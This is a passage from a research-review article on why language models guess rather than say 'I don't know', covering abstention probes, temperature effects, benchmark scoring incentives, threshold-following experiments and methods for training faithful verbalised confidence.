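The default differs between models. Kazei built a set of 784 questions that includes obscure facts from before the models' training ended, so that the older questions wouldn't all be easy. Qwen3-1.7B declined 147 questions, all about events after its training data ended. It never declined an obscure older question, though it got about two thirds of them wrong. Its abstentions therefore seem to depend on cues such as a recent year rather than on a lack of knowledge. Kazei concludes that this model answers by default.

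Kazei also trained probes on the network's state just before the first token and compared them with classifiers that used only features of the question. In Qwen3-1.7B, the probe was 7.4 percentage points better at predicting whether the model would decline or give a wrong answer. But it was at most about 3 points better at predicting whether an answer would be right, which is within the noise.

On a balanced sample from PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, the probe for correctness beat the question-only classifiers by 24.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B, but by only 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B. Most of Llama's advantage remained when Kazei left out the questions the model declined, or tested the probe on a different set of questions without retraining it. Size doesn't explain the difference between the models, because the probe's advantage was only 5.8 points for a Qwen model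 with 4 billion parameters.

One possible explanation is post-training. Llama 3's developers looked for questions that the model answered confidently but wrongly, and trained it to decline them. The published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma 2 describe no such step. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't prove the cause. Still, the Llama result counts against the second of the word-level argument's three further assumptions, because the network's state before the first token differs between questions it can and can't answer. The features that Ferrando and colleagues found suggest that training can also connect such a difference to abstention.

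### How much the first word settles

The first token predicted the type of response in 97.6 per cent of cases, but that doesn't mean it caused the rest. Kazei tested this by changing the state of Qwen3-1.7B once, just before the first token, on 30 questions that it had answered wrongly. A strong enough change made 97 per cent of the responses begin with words the model usually uses to decline, such as "As of my knowledge cutoff". Only 30 per cent of them were abstentions. The others went on to give an answer, such as "As of 2024" followed by a name. Forcing the opening words without changing the network's state also led to abstention in about a third of cases.

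When the model was forced to open this way on questions it had originally answered correctly, about half its responses still gave the correct fact. When it was forced to begin as if answering questions it had declined, it mostly gave wrong answers. The first token therefore strongly affects whether the model attempts an answer, but it doesn't add or remove the fact itself. "I don't know" would probably be harder to continue with an answer than "As of", so a model that declines with "I don't know" might behave differently.

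Models also sometimes begin as if to answer and then abstain, without any intervention. Nguyen and colleagues found this in most of the 2.4 per cent of cases where the margin's sign and the full response disagreed. In an invented example, "The engraver's birthplace is not recorded in the passage", the first word belongs to the commitment set, but the response as a whole is an abstention.

A model can also choose between different answers later in its response. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* tracked this choice through GPT-3.5's responses to about 30 questions from each of seven tasks. At each token of a greedy response, the researchers substituted every alternative token that had a probability of at least 5 per cent, sampled 30 continuations from each, and recorded the final answers to see where the response forked towards different answers.

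In one response, the correct answer, the actress Robin Tunney, remained the most likely until the 34th token. There the model wrongly named Mia Sara as the actress born on a certain date, and nearly all the probability shifted to her. Some seemingly trivial tokens also changed the likely answer. In a school mathematics problem, the most common final answer was $3,528 if the next token was an opening bracket but $504 if it was "by". For most of the responses, sampling had a more than 80 per cent chance of producing at least one token that substantially shifted the distribution of final answers.

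GPT-3.5 is an old model, and most of these tasks involved step-by-step reasoning, which has more points where the answer could change than a short factual reply does. The study also tracked which answer the model would give, not whether it would abstain. Still, it shows that a model can decide early to attempt an answer and only much later which answer to give.

### Models that notice what is missing and answer anyway

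A reasoning model writes a long deliberation before its answer, so the margin at its first token may be a poor predictor of whether it will abstain. Deliberation gives the model time to detect that a question lacks necessary information, but the model doesn't always abstain when it detects this.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, tested two open reasoning models, a DeepSeek-R1 model with 14 billion parameters and a Qwen3 model with 30 billion. The questions came from mathematics, science, history and medicine, and lacked information needed for a unique answer. A second language model judged whether the reasoning in each response recognised that something was missing and whether the final answer abstained. The DeepSeek model detected the problem in 45.3 per cent of cases but abstained in only 18.6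 per cent, so it still answered about three in five of the questions where it had detected the problem. The Qwen model's results were similar.

Gu and colleagues compared three remedies. The first was prompting the model to check whether it had all the necessary information. The second was reinforcement learning that rewarded both correct answers and justified abstentions. The third, which they call Judge-Then-Solve, trained the model to begin its reasoning by checking the question and writing a verdict of ANSWERABLE or UNANSWERABLE. If the verdict was UNANSWERABLE, the model had to stop reasoning and abstain.

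| Model and method | Detected missing information | Abstained | Abstained after detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, original | 45.3% | 18.6% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek, prompt | 56.5% | 52.7% | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek, reinforcement learning | 64.7% | 52.7% | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek, Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3, original | 52.9% | 21.1% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3, prompt | 72.8% | 65.8% | 90.4% |
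| Qwen3, reinforcement learning | 69.4% | 63.6% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3, Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 99.3% |

The large effect of a simple prompt suggests that the original models could already abstain but had little tendency to. The values near 100 per cent for Judge-Then-Solve are not very surprising, because the training rewarded the model for making its final answer match its verdict. The method's effect on detection is more informative. It was large for DeepSeek, but Qwen3's detection rate was almost the same as with the prompt, and Qwen3 still missed more than a quarter of the incomplete questions.

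The verdict also concerns the whole response, because it determines whether the model will give an answer at all. The model writes it after examining the question but before trying to solve it. Writing the verdict at this point shortened responses to the incomplete questions from more than 2,600 tokens to about 350, but it also made the models decline some questions they could have answered. On questions with all the necessary information, the share of correct answers fell from 91.8 to 86.8 per cent for DeepSeek and from 97.5 to 93.4 per cent for Qwen3.

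## Why does a model that is unsure guess instead of saying "I don't know"?

A model can guess even when its probabilities are a good measure of its doubt. The engraver model gives Porto, its best answer, a probability of only 0.40, yet at a temperature of 1 it names a town in 85 per cent of its responses, because sampling only reproduces the answer distribution. To abstain whenever confidence is low, a system needs a rule that moves all the probability to "I don't know" when confidence falls below a threshold.

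### Sampling and threshold rules

When the engraver model names a town, it names Porto 47 per cent of the time. Suppose Porto is also the right answer to 47 per cent of such questions. A rule that answers only when the most likely town's probability reaches a threshold would abstain every time at 0.5 and answer Porto every time at 0.4. Sampling instead gives a less likely town in 45 per cent of responses.

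The model's 15 per cent abstention rate is the probability that it writes "I don't know", which depends partly on how often such text appeared in training. Porto is wrong 53 per cent of the time, so the abstention rate doesn't measure the model's doubt about the town. Another model could be just as unsure about the engraver and give "I don't know" a probability of zero.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, lists what a model needs to benefit from following a threshold. Abstention must be an available reply, and the model must apply the threshold to a probability of being right. It must also have a usable estimate of that probability and use it. Good calibration and informative hidden states help only with the estimate.

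A program outside the model can make the comparison by checking whether repeated answers agree. Suppose it draws ten responses to the engraver question and shows a town only if more than half of them name it. Some town would still pass by chance about 19 per cent of the time, or about 6 per cent with 50 responses. No town has a true share above one half, so with enough responses the program would almost always abstain.

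### How temperature changes the abstention rate

A lower temperature makes the engraver model more decisive, but in favour of answering:

| Temperature | Probability of "I don't know" |
|---|---|
| 2 | 20% |
| 1 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 7% |
| 0 | 0% |

At a temperature of 0.5, the sampler squares the probability of each first token and rescales the squares to sum to one. The probability of "I" falls from 15 per cent to 7 per cent (0.15² = 0.0225, out of a total of 0.319). At a temperature of 0, the sampler always picks "She", so the model never abstains.

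Lowering the temperature has the opposite effect if "I" is the most likely first token. In the version of the model where further training raised the probability of "I don't know" to 0.60, a temperature of 0.5 raises it to 0.85 and a temperature of 0 raises it to 1. Greedy decoding therefore produces a firm decision, but the decision depends on which first token is most likely, not on the chance that the best answer is right.

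The size of the effect also depends on how the software splits the options into tokens. Suppose the model responded with only a name or "I don't know", with probabilities of 0.40 for Porto, 0.25 for Portimão, 0.20 for Braga and 0.15 for "I don't know". The table compares three ways of splitting these responses.

| First tokens | "I don't know" at temperature 1 | At temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
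| Each town has its own | 15% | 7.9% |
| Porto and Portimão share "Port" | 15% | 4.6% |
| Each town has its own, and so do three equally likely wordings of "I don't know" | 15% | 2.8% |

Responses that share a first token have an advantage at the first step. If two towns with probabilities of 0.40 and 0.25 share a first token, the sampler squares their combined probability, and 0.65² is 0.42. If their first tokens differ, it squares each probability separately, and 0.40² + 0.25² is only 0.22. At a temperature of 1 there is no squaring, so sharing a first token makes no difference.

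Cutting off the tail of the distribution can have the opposite effect. When every town has its own first token, "I" ranks fourth, so a sampler that keeps only the three most likely first tokens drops it and the model never abstains. When Porto and Portimão share "Port", "I" moves up to third and keeps its 15 per cent. Real systems keep many more than three tokens, so this would mostly affect rarer responses.

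The argument for word-level hesitation is partly right, because at temperatures other than 1 the abstention rate depends on details of the vocabulary unrelated to the engraver. But the rate still measures how often the model abstains on the whole question, and developers can measure it at the settings they use.

### Why pretraining produces guesses

Kalai and colleagues offer separate explanations for the two stages of training. Their explanation for pretraining compares writing valid text with the easier task of recognising it. They imagine a test in which half the items are valid texts from the training distribution and half are errors chosen uniformly at random. A language model can take this test by accepting every text to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If the training text contains no errors, then

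error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V| / |E| − δ

where the error rate is the probability that the model writes an error, |V| is the number of valid texts, and δ measures miscalibration. More exactly, δ is the gap between the share of training text and the share of the model's own text that the model would accept.

The factor of two comes from the two halves of the test. The model gives each error it accepts a probability above 1/|E|, so it writes accepted errors at least as often as they appear among random errors. It gives each valid text it rejects a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the total probability of these texts is at most |V|/|E|. But if δ is zero, the model must give all rejected texts the same total probability as they have in the training distribution, so the rest of that probability goes to rejected errors.

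For a birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E|, the ratio of valid responses to errors, is about 0.005. If the right date never appeared in training and no pattern reveals it, the model can't recognise it, so the misclassification rate is high and the model must often write wrong dates.

Kalai and colleagues also estimate how common such facts are. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, they expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of birthday facts. They use the share of facts seen once to estimate the share never seen, which a model could still get wrong even if it remembered every fact it saw once. Estimating unseen facts this way goes back to Alan Turing and resembles the correction that McCabe and colleagues borrowed from ecology.

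The full theorem gives a weaker bound than the 20 per cent example when there is little training data, because it subtracts a further (35 + 6 ln *N*) / √*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. This term is about 0.90 for 10,000 examples, which makes the bound useless, but falls to 0.12 for a million and 0.015 for a hundred million. The theorem also assumes that each fact has one wording and that the right answers follow no pattern. The second assumption is reasonable for birthdays, but may fail for an engraver's birthplace, since the engraver's name may give a clue to it.

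A model could avoid all these errors by always abstaining, but then it would no longer match its training text. People mostly write about a birthplace when they know it, so suppose that texts about engravers' birthplaces name a town 85 per cent of the time and call the birthplace unknown the other 15 per cent. A model that has never seen this engraver's birthplace can match the 85 per cent only by guessing towns. If it always abstained, δ would be 0.85. It would also give zero probability to every text that names the right town, and its pretraining loss on those texts would be infinite.

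The bound behind this explanation would also apply to a system that produced whole responses at once instead of one token at a time, provided it was trained to fit the distribution of text. But the explanation doesn't apply to every language model. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise writes "I don't know". This system never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated, as measured by δ. In a summary of the work for OpenAI, they reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain.

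Some wrong answers come from a poor method rather than missing facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one. In such a case, a better method helps more than abstaining.

### When guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but tests of language models usually reward guessing. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0, and "I don't know" *a* points. If the model's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* points on average, so the model should answer if *p* is greater than *a*. With Porto right 47 per cent of the time, the model should guess if abstaining earns nothing, but not if abstaining earns 0.5 points.

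The same rule can take the form of a penalty. Let "I don't know" earn 0 and a wrong answer lose *t* / (1 − *t*) points. The average score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

This is above zero exactly when *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. The number *t* is the correctness threshold.

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for answering Porto | Better choice |
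|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.47 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.06 | Abstain |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.12 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −4.30 | Abstain |

The preprint by Kalai and colleagues gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.

Most benchmarks use a threshold of 0. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular ones, including the science test GPQA and the programming test SWE-bench. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but under its instructions "I don't know" may score lower than a fair response containing a hallucination.

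Training towards such a score pushes a model to stop abstaining and to give its best answer every time. In the engraver example, suppose that when the model names a town, it names each one with a probability equal to that town's chance of being right. At a temperature of 1, the model then scores 0.31 on average. Dropping "I don't know" raises the score to 0.36, and always answering Porto raises it to 0.47. The best-scoring model's answers show no sign of doubt, although it has no more information about the engraver than before.

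Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing maximises the score under right-or-wrong grading. They also argue that developers optimise models for the main benchmarks, and that adding a few hallucination tests can't outweigh those benchmarks. But they don't measure how much of a model's guessing comes from training towards such scores, or how much remains from pretraining.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that existing benchmarks state in their instructions how confident a model should be before it answers. Some human exams, such as India's JEE entrance exam, already announce a penalty for wrong answers. If the confidence threshold is secret, a model that answers more often does better when the penalty is low, and one that abstains more often does better when it is high. When the instructions state the threshold, a single policy can do best at every threshold by answering only when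 the model's chance of being right is high enough.

Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. A tester can check it by comparing the rates of right and wrong answers across confidence thresholds, without asking the model for a numerical confidence or adding up the probabilities of every possible wording of an answer.

### Models that are told the scoring rule

The same four researchers tried stated thresholds in a 2026 case study in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. According to Moon, the four frontier models they tested abstained more as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, however, all four scored lower than a model that always abstained. The models' answers must therefore have been right less than 75 per cent of the time at the first threshold and less than 90 per cent at the second.

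Moon, an independent researcher, ran a more detailed test on four smaller open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. Moon tested each at three stages of post-training, for 12 versions in total. The prompt stated the threshold and the credit for abstaining. In some conditions, Moon added a line that limited the reply to an answer or the words "I abstain". The table gives the average abstention rate on 500 trivia and general-knowledge questions.

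| Prompt | No scoring rule | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line had a very large effect on abstention, while the threshold had almost none. Without the line, raising the threshold made the models abstain slightly less, when it should have made them abstain more. Other changes in wording also mattered. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained 35 per cent of the time with one paraphrase of the rule and 10 per cent with another. When they were given no threshold and just told to say "I don't know" if they didn't know, they abstained 55 per cent of the time.

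Moon also checked whether models were consistent on individual questions. A model with a fixed belief about its answer would be inconsistent if it declined a question at one threshold but answered it at a higher one. Without the extra line, the models did this on an average of 13.5 per cent of questions, and one version did it on 40 per cent. These decisions aren't necessarily all mistakes, because reading a different threshold might change a model's belief.

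With the extra line, the models rarely contradicted themselves, but they declined to answer almost every question. At a threshold of 0.5, the released version of OLMo 3 abstained on 483 of 500 questions. When Moon told it never to abstain, it answered 32 per cent of those 483 correctly, so the extra line had led it to withhold about 155 correct answers.

Moon tested whether the models guess because they lack a good estimate of their chance of being right. The prompt showed a model its own answer to a question, stated the probability that it was correct, gave the threshold and asked whether to answer or abstain. The 12 versions averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it. The average rose to 0.18 when the prompt described the choice abstractly and left out the question and answer. The test is less conclusive for Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, because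 their decisions depended about as much on their own assessment of the answer as on the stated probability.

Some larger models did follow a supplied probability. Qwen3-14B, for example, scored 0.46 on the same scale. But raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased its abstention on ordinary questions by only 3.4 percentage points. Its ability to compare two numbers evidently didn't carry over to decisions about its own answers.

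A second language model judged whether each reply was an abstention, so the counts may include errors. Without the "I abstain" line, more than a third of the replies it counted as abstentions didn't say so in their first sentence. Moon checked the judge against 240 replies labelled by hand with help from another model, and the judge agreed with 97 per cent of the labels. The difference between 20 and 91 per cent is too large for the judge's errors to explain.

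In other studies that Moon reviews, models responded more to stated stakes, though rarely by the right amount. Kumaran and colleagues found that large models abstained more as the threshold rose, and that confidence had a causal effect on abstention in one model. But GPT-4o abstained on 47 per cent of questions at a threshold of only 10 per cent. Another study, *RiskEval*, found that abstention hardly changed as the stated penalty rose. So models can use their confidence to decide when to abstain, but stating a threshold or penalty in the prompt doesn't reliably control when they do.

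These failures don't refute the proposal by Kalai and colleagues, who want benchmarks to change so that developers have a reason to train models to follow such rules. Nobody had trained the models in Moon's main test to do this. The results are evidence, however, that adding the rule to a prompt is not enough. A model that abstains more often after such a change may only be responding to the wording.

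### Training models to abstain

Developers can teach a model to abstain through supervised training on questions it is likely to get wrong, as Llama 3's developers did. Moon credits several papers, including *R-Tuning* (2024), with teaching models to decline questions beyond their knowledge. Other researchers added a "don't know" token to the vocabulary, which makes abstention easy to detect. But the model learns to produce this token when it is uncertain about the next token, so uncertainty about wording could trigger it too.

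Moon tried to train the released OLMo 3 model to follow a threshold. Using 2,276 trivia questions, Moon trained it to answer when there was no threshold, but at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 to answer only if its estimated chance of being right was above the threshold. The estimate came from P(True), the probability the model gives to its own answer being correct, which Moon adjusted to match accuracy on labelled questions.

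The trained model answered 31 per cent of test questions at a threshold of 0.5, but only 17 per cent at 0.3, where it should have answered at least as many. At 0.75, it answered 1 per cent. It also abstained on 94 to 95 per cent of the questions that the original model had an estimated chance above 0.75 of answering correctly, although by the standard of its own training data it should have answered them.

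Its abstention was also fragile. When Moon added a request for a reply of only a few words, the share of questions the model answered at 0.75 rose from 1 per cent to more than 93 per cent. That request has no bearing on whether an answer is right, so the model's abstention apparently depended on the form of the prompt.

Part of the problem may have been that training used only two thresholds, one of which called for abstention almost every time. Moon trained another version on four thresholds, and it answered 64 per cent of questions at 0.3, 27 per cent at 0.5 and 5 per cent at 0.75. The model now answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, as it should, and it scored better than always abstaining at two thresholds it hadn't seen, 0.4 and 0.6. At 0.75 it scored no better than always abstaining, and asking for a short reply again made it answer 93 per cent of questions. This version also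 had 50 per cent more training examples, so the variety of thresholds may not explain all of the improvement.

The same method worked better on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. After training on the two thresholds, the model scored higher than always abstaining would at a threshold of 0.75, while the original model scored lower. This result comes from one training run tested on 500 questions, but it shows that the failure on OLMo 3 doesn't hold for every model.

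Reinforcement learning can reward abstention directly, but results are mixed in the work that Moon reviews. In one study, the trained model's decisions were insensitive to the threshold in the prompt. According to another, a model can collapse into abstaining on every question. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model to read the penalty from the prompt, but it responded only weakly. Training a separate model for each penalty worked well when the penalty was high. It may therefore be easier to train a model for one fixed level of caution than to train one that lets users choose the level.

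Post-training can also improve a model's decisions while making its confidence less accurate. In all four families that Moon studied, preference training made the models more overconfident on multiple-choice questions, by an average of 9 percentage points. The same step improved all four families' scores under the stated rule at a threshold of 0.75, although they still scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

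### A threshold outside the model

The alternative is a program outside the model that hides doubtful answers, like the one at Capital One. Moon tested this with the adjusted P(True) estimate. The program showed an answer only if the estimate was above the threshold, so raising the threshold could never make it show more answers. If the 12 versions had to answer everything, they would get about 47 of every 100 questions right. The figures below are also per 100 questions, calculated from Moon's average scores and answer rates. The last column compares the program's score with the score for always abstaining, in points per 100 questions. A right answer earns 1 point, and abstaining earns points equal to the threshold.

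| Threshold | Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Gain over always abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | "I abstain" line | 6 | 1 | 93 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | Outside program | 32 | 14 | 54 | 9.2 |
| 0.75 | "I abstain" line | 8 | 1 | 91 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | Outside program | 14 | 3 | 83 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | "I abstain" line | 7 | 1 | 92 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | Outside program | 4 | 0 | 96 | 0.1 |

At 0.5, the program was clearly better because it showed many more right answers, although it also showed more wrong ones. At 0.75, the difference between the methods was too small to be sure of, and at 0.9 both scored about the same as always abstaining. The program doesn't seem to have been better at choosing which questions to answer, because accuracy did not clearly differ when Moon made both methods answer the same number of questions.

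The table also shows that the program withheld many right answers: about 15 of the 47 even at a threshold of 0.5, and about 43 at 0.9. Some of these refusals are justified. If Porto is right 47 per cent of the time, a rule with a threshold of 0.5 should decline the question, even though this withholds a right answer almost half the time. With better information about which answers are right, the program would withhold fewer of them, and with perfect information it would withhold none.

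The program also needs labelled questions like the ones it will face. For the figures above, Moon adjusted the estimates on questions from the same two sets as the test. When Moon adjusted them on TriviaQA and applied them to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, the program answered 29 per cent of questions at a threshold of 0.75 and scored lower than it would have by always abstaining. When Moon adjusted them on PopQA and applied them to TriviaQA, the program was too cautious but still beat the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 0.5.

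## Can one response say how sure the model is, and of which parts?

If a program hides doubtful answers, the reader sees either an answer with no sign of doubt or no answer. The model could instead state its doubt in the response. Asked where the engraver was born, for example, it could write "Probably Porto, but I'm not sure" rather than "She was born in Porto". Researchers call this verbalised confidence, and the model can express it as a number or a phrase.

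A response has faithful uncertainty if the doubt it expresses matches how much the model's own answers vary. By this standard, "Probably Porto" is better than "She was born in Porto", but still a little too strong, because "probably" suggests more than an even chance and Porto accounts for 40 per cent of the model's responses, or 47 per cent of those that name a town. "Possibly Porto" would be closer. A faithful response can still be wrong. If a model always answers Porto, "certainly Porto" is faithful even if the engraver was born in Braga.

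### Comparing hedges with repeated answers

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, gave each claim in a response two scores between 0 and 1. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give the claim after seeing only the response. Confidence is the share of further responses to the same question, 20 in their tests, that don't contradict the claim. The faithfulness of the response is then

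1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence| over its claims

In the engraver example, 45 per cent of responses name a town other than Porto. "I don't know" does not contradict "Porto", so the confidence in Porto is 0.55 by this measure. "She was born in Porto" has a decisiveness of 1 and therefore a faithfulness of 0.55. If a reader took "possibly Porto" to mean a probability of 0.50, that response would have a faithfulness of 0.95.

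A simple average over many questions would favour models that rarely vary their answers, because their unhedged statements are usually faithful. Yona and colleagues therefore sorted the answers into ten bands of confidence and gave each band equal weight. They call the resulting score conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). A perfectly faithful model scores 1. A model that never hedges scores about 0.5, because its faithfulness always equals its confidence, which averages 0.5 across the bands.

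The tests covered GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three Gemini models, with questions from PopQA and from real Google searches. Gemini Ultra judged both decisiveness and contradiction. When simply told to answer, the models hardly ever hedged and scored 0.52 to 0.57. Telling them to hedge when uncertain raised the best score to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on PopQA, but with the same instruction Gemini Ultra scored only 0.59 on the search questions. The models often hedged answers that they gave consistently and failed to hedge answers that varied from one attempt to the next.

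These scores exclude abstentions, which rose from 1 per cent of responses with the plain instruction to 10 per cent with the instruction to hedge. A model therefore got no credit for saying "I don't know" to the questions it was least sure about. But *Metacognition in LLMs*, a later survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), also reports that frontier models still largely fail to express their uncertainty faithfully, even with specialised prompts.

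### Training on whether answers are right

The first successful training method had a different target. Lin and colleagues, who wanted models to express doubt about claims and not tokens, trained GPT-3 in 2022 to state how likely its answers to arithmetic questions were to be right. They worked in three steps:

1. They sorted addition, subtraction and similar questions into narrow types, for example by the number of digits.
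2. GPT-3 answered 100 questions of each type, and the researchers calculated the share it got right.
3. They trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 of these questions and answers, each followed by the accuracy for its type, such as "Confidence: 61%".

The label doesn't depend on the individual answer. GPT-3 was bad at multiplying two-digit numbers, so even 10 × 10 = 100 would get a low-confidence label.

Lin and colleagues then tested the model on two new kinds of question. Each question in one set had many correct answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208", while the other set used multiplication and division. The table gives, as a percentage, the mean squared error between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better.

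| Source of the confidence | Many correct answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's stated confidence | 22.0 | 15.5 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 37.4 | 10.4 |
| The same number for every question | 34.1 | 15.3 |

Stated confidence was clearly the best method on questions with many correct answers, where token probabilities are spread over all the acceptable replies. On multiplication and division, it did no better than one fixed number chosen from the training questions. The experiment showed that a model can learn to state a useful confidence, but the skill carried over only partly to new questions.

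In another version, GPT-3 expressed its confidence in words. First names such as "john" and "sam" worked slightly better as labels than "low" and "high". The model evidently learned what each label meant from the training examples, and the ordinary meaning of the words didn't help.

*Uncertainty Distillation*, a method by Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025), uses the model's confidence in each answer instead of its accuracy on a type of question. The researchers had a model answer each of 20,000 questions 100 times, grouped identical answers, and calculated each answer's share of the samples. They checked which answers were correct and fitted a curve that converts a share into a probability of being right. If answers with a share of 0.90 were right only 70 per cent of the time, the curve would turn 0.90 into 0.70. They divided the probabilities into five levels, from "very low confidence"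 to "very high confidence", and trained the model to write its answer followed by the matching phrase.

The trained model needs only one response to state its confidence. The table compares how well three methods separated right answers from wrong ones: the trained model's stated confidence, an untrained model's stated confidence, and grouping 20 samples by meaning. MMLU consists of exam questions, and SocialIQA consists of questions about everyday social situations.

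| Model and questions | AUROC, asking | AUROC, 20 samples | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, MMLU | 0.548 | 0.646 | 0.743 |
| Ministral 8B, MMLU | 0.587 | 0.667 | 0.693 |
| Llama 3B, SocialIQA | 0.545 | 0.601 | 0.784 |
| Ministral 8B, SocialIQA | 0.539 | 0.603 | 0.632 |

The training lowered Llama's accuracy on MMLU to 53.2 per cent, compared with 61.3 per cent for the untrained model that was asked for its confidence. All the questions in the table are multiple choice, so it was trivial to recognise when two answers were the same. The results don't show how well the method would work when an answer can be worded in many ways.

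### Training on the model's own answers

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning needs no correct answers. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each of 5,654 PopQA questions ten times. For each answer, they counted how many of the other nine contradicted it and turned the count into a confidence score. They then matched the score to a phrase, using a scale based on research into how people understand such phrases. For example, a confidence between 0.40 and 0.55 becomes "possible", and one above 0.90 becomes "certain". A second language model worked the phrase into the answer, and they trained the first model on all ten hedged answers to every question.

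Training on all ten answers, not just the most common one, is meant to leave the answer distribution unchanged. Suppose the engraver model learned its task perfectly. Its responses contradict Porto 45 per cent of the time, Portimão 60 per cent and Braga 65 per cent, so its confidence in the three towns is 0.55, 0.40 and 0.35. On the scale, Porto is "possible" and the other two are "somewhat doubtful". The trained model would respond as follows.

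| Opening | Probability | Continuation |
|---|---|---|
| It is possible that | 0.40 | Porto |
| It is somewhat doubtful that | 0.45 | Portimão (0.25) or Braga (0.20) |
| I don't know | 0.15 | end of response |

Each town keeps its old probability, but the response now expresses doubt about the whole answer before the model has written any part of a town's name. According to the argument for word-level hesitation, this can't happen.

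Putting the hedge first can change the answer under greedy decoding. "Somewhat doubtful" is the more likely hedge because two towns share it, so the model would write that and then Portimão, although Porto is still its most likely answer. Eikema and colleagues also tried adding the hedge after the answer, as in "It is possible", which avoids this problem.

The table gives the cMFG scores on PopQA, under greedy decoding and with GPT-5 as the judge.

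| Model | Plain prompt | Prompt to hedge | Trained, hedge within answer | Trained, hedge after answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2, 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

The largest model did almost as well on two other sets of questions, scoring 0.76 and 0.77 when the hedge was part of the answer. Its accuracy fell slightly, at worst from 44.7 to 41.4 per cent. Responses sampled without greedy decoding scored 0.76, so the hedges matched the model's less likely answers too. The distribution of answers barely changed, so the training mostly altered how the model expressed them.

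The hedges are sometimes misleading. When OLMo 2 answered PopQA questions with the hedge inside the answer, it called its answer "impossible" 34 per cent of the time and "almost impossible" another 20 per cent. PopQA is hard for this model, which often spreads its probability over many names. If its best guess for a film's director has a confidence of 0.05, the scale produces a sentence saying it is impossible that this person directed the film. A reader would take that as evidence against the name, but every other name is also unlikely according to the model, so "I don't know" would be a better response.

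### Rewarding an accurate statement of confidence

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, replaced the fixed training examples with rewards. Metacognition means monitoring and regulating one's own thinking, and here the feedback concerns how well a model judges its own performance. The training repeats four steps:

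1. The model writes several responses to a question and gives every sentence a confidence score.
2. A program estimates the model's confidence in each sentence from how consistent the responses are, and rewards scores that match it. It also rewards correct answers, scores that match accuracy, and the right format.
3. The model predicts what share of the scores in its response are close to the estimates.
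4. If a response is more faithful than the average for that question, the program multiplies the faithfulness part of its learning signal by 1 + *Z*, where *Z* = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)².

Suppose three of the four scores in a faithful response are close. If the model predicts that the share of close scores is 0.75, *Z* is 1 and the response counts double. If it predicts 0.25, *Z* is 0.75 and the response counts 1.75 times. After training, a separate language model turns the scores into hedges that suit the text.

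The researchers trained on 2,000 PopQA questions and tested on ten datasets, including mathematics and science. They used a revised score called cMFG*, so the figures below aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Specialised prompt | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 0.51 |
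| With metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| The same, rewritten as hedges | 0.82 | 0.83 |

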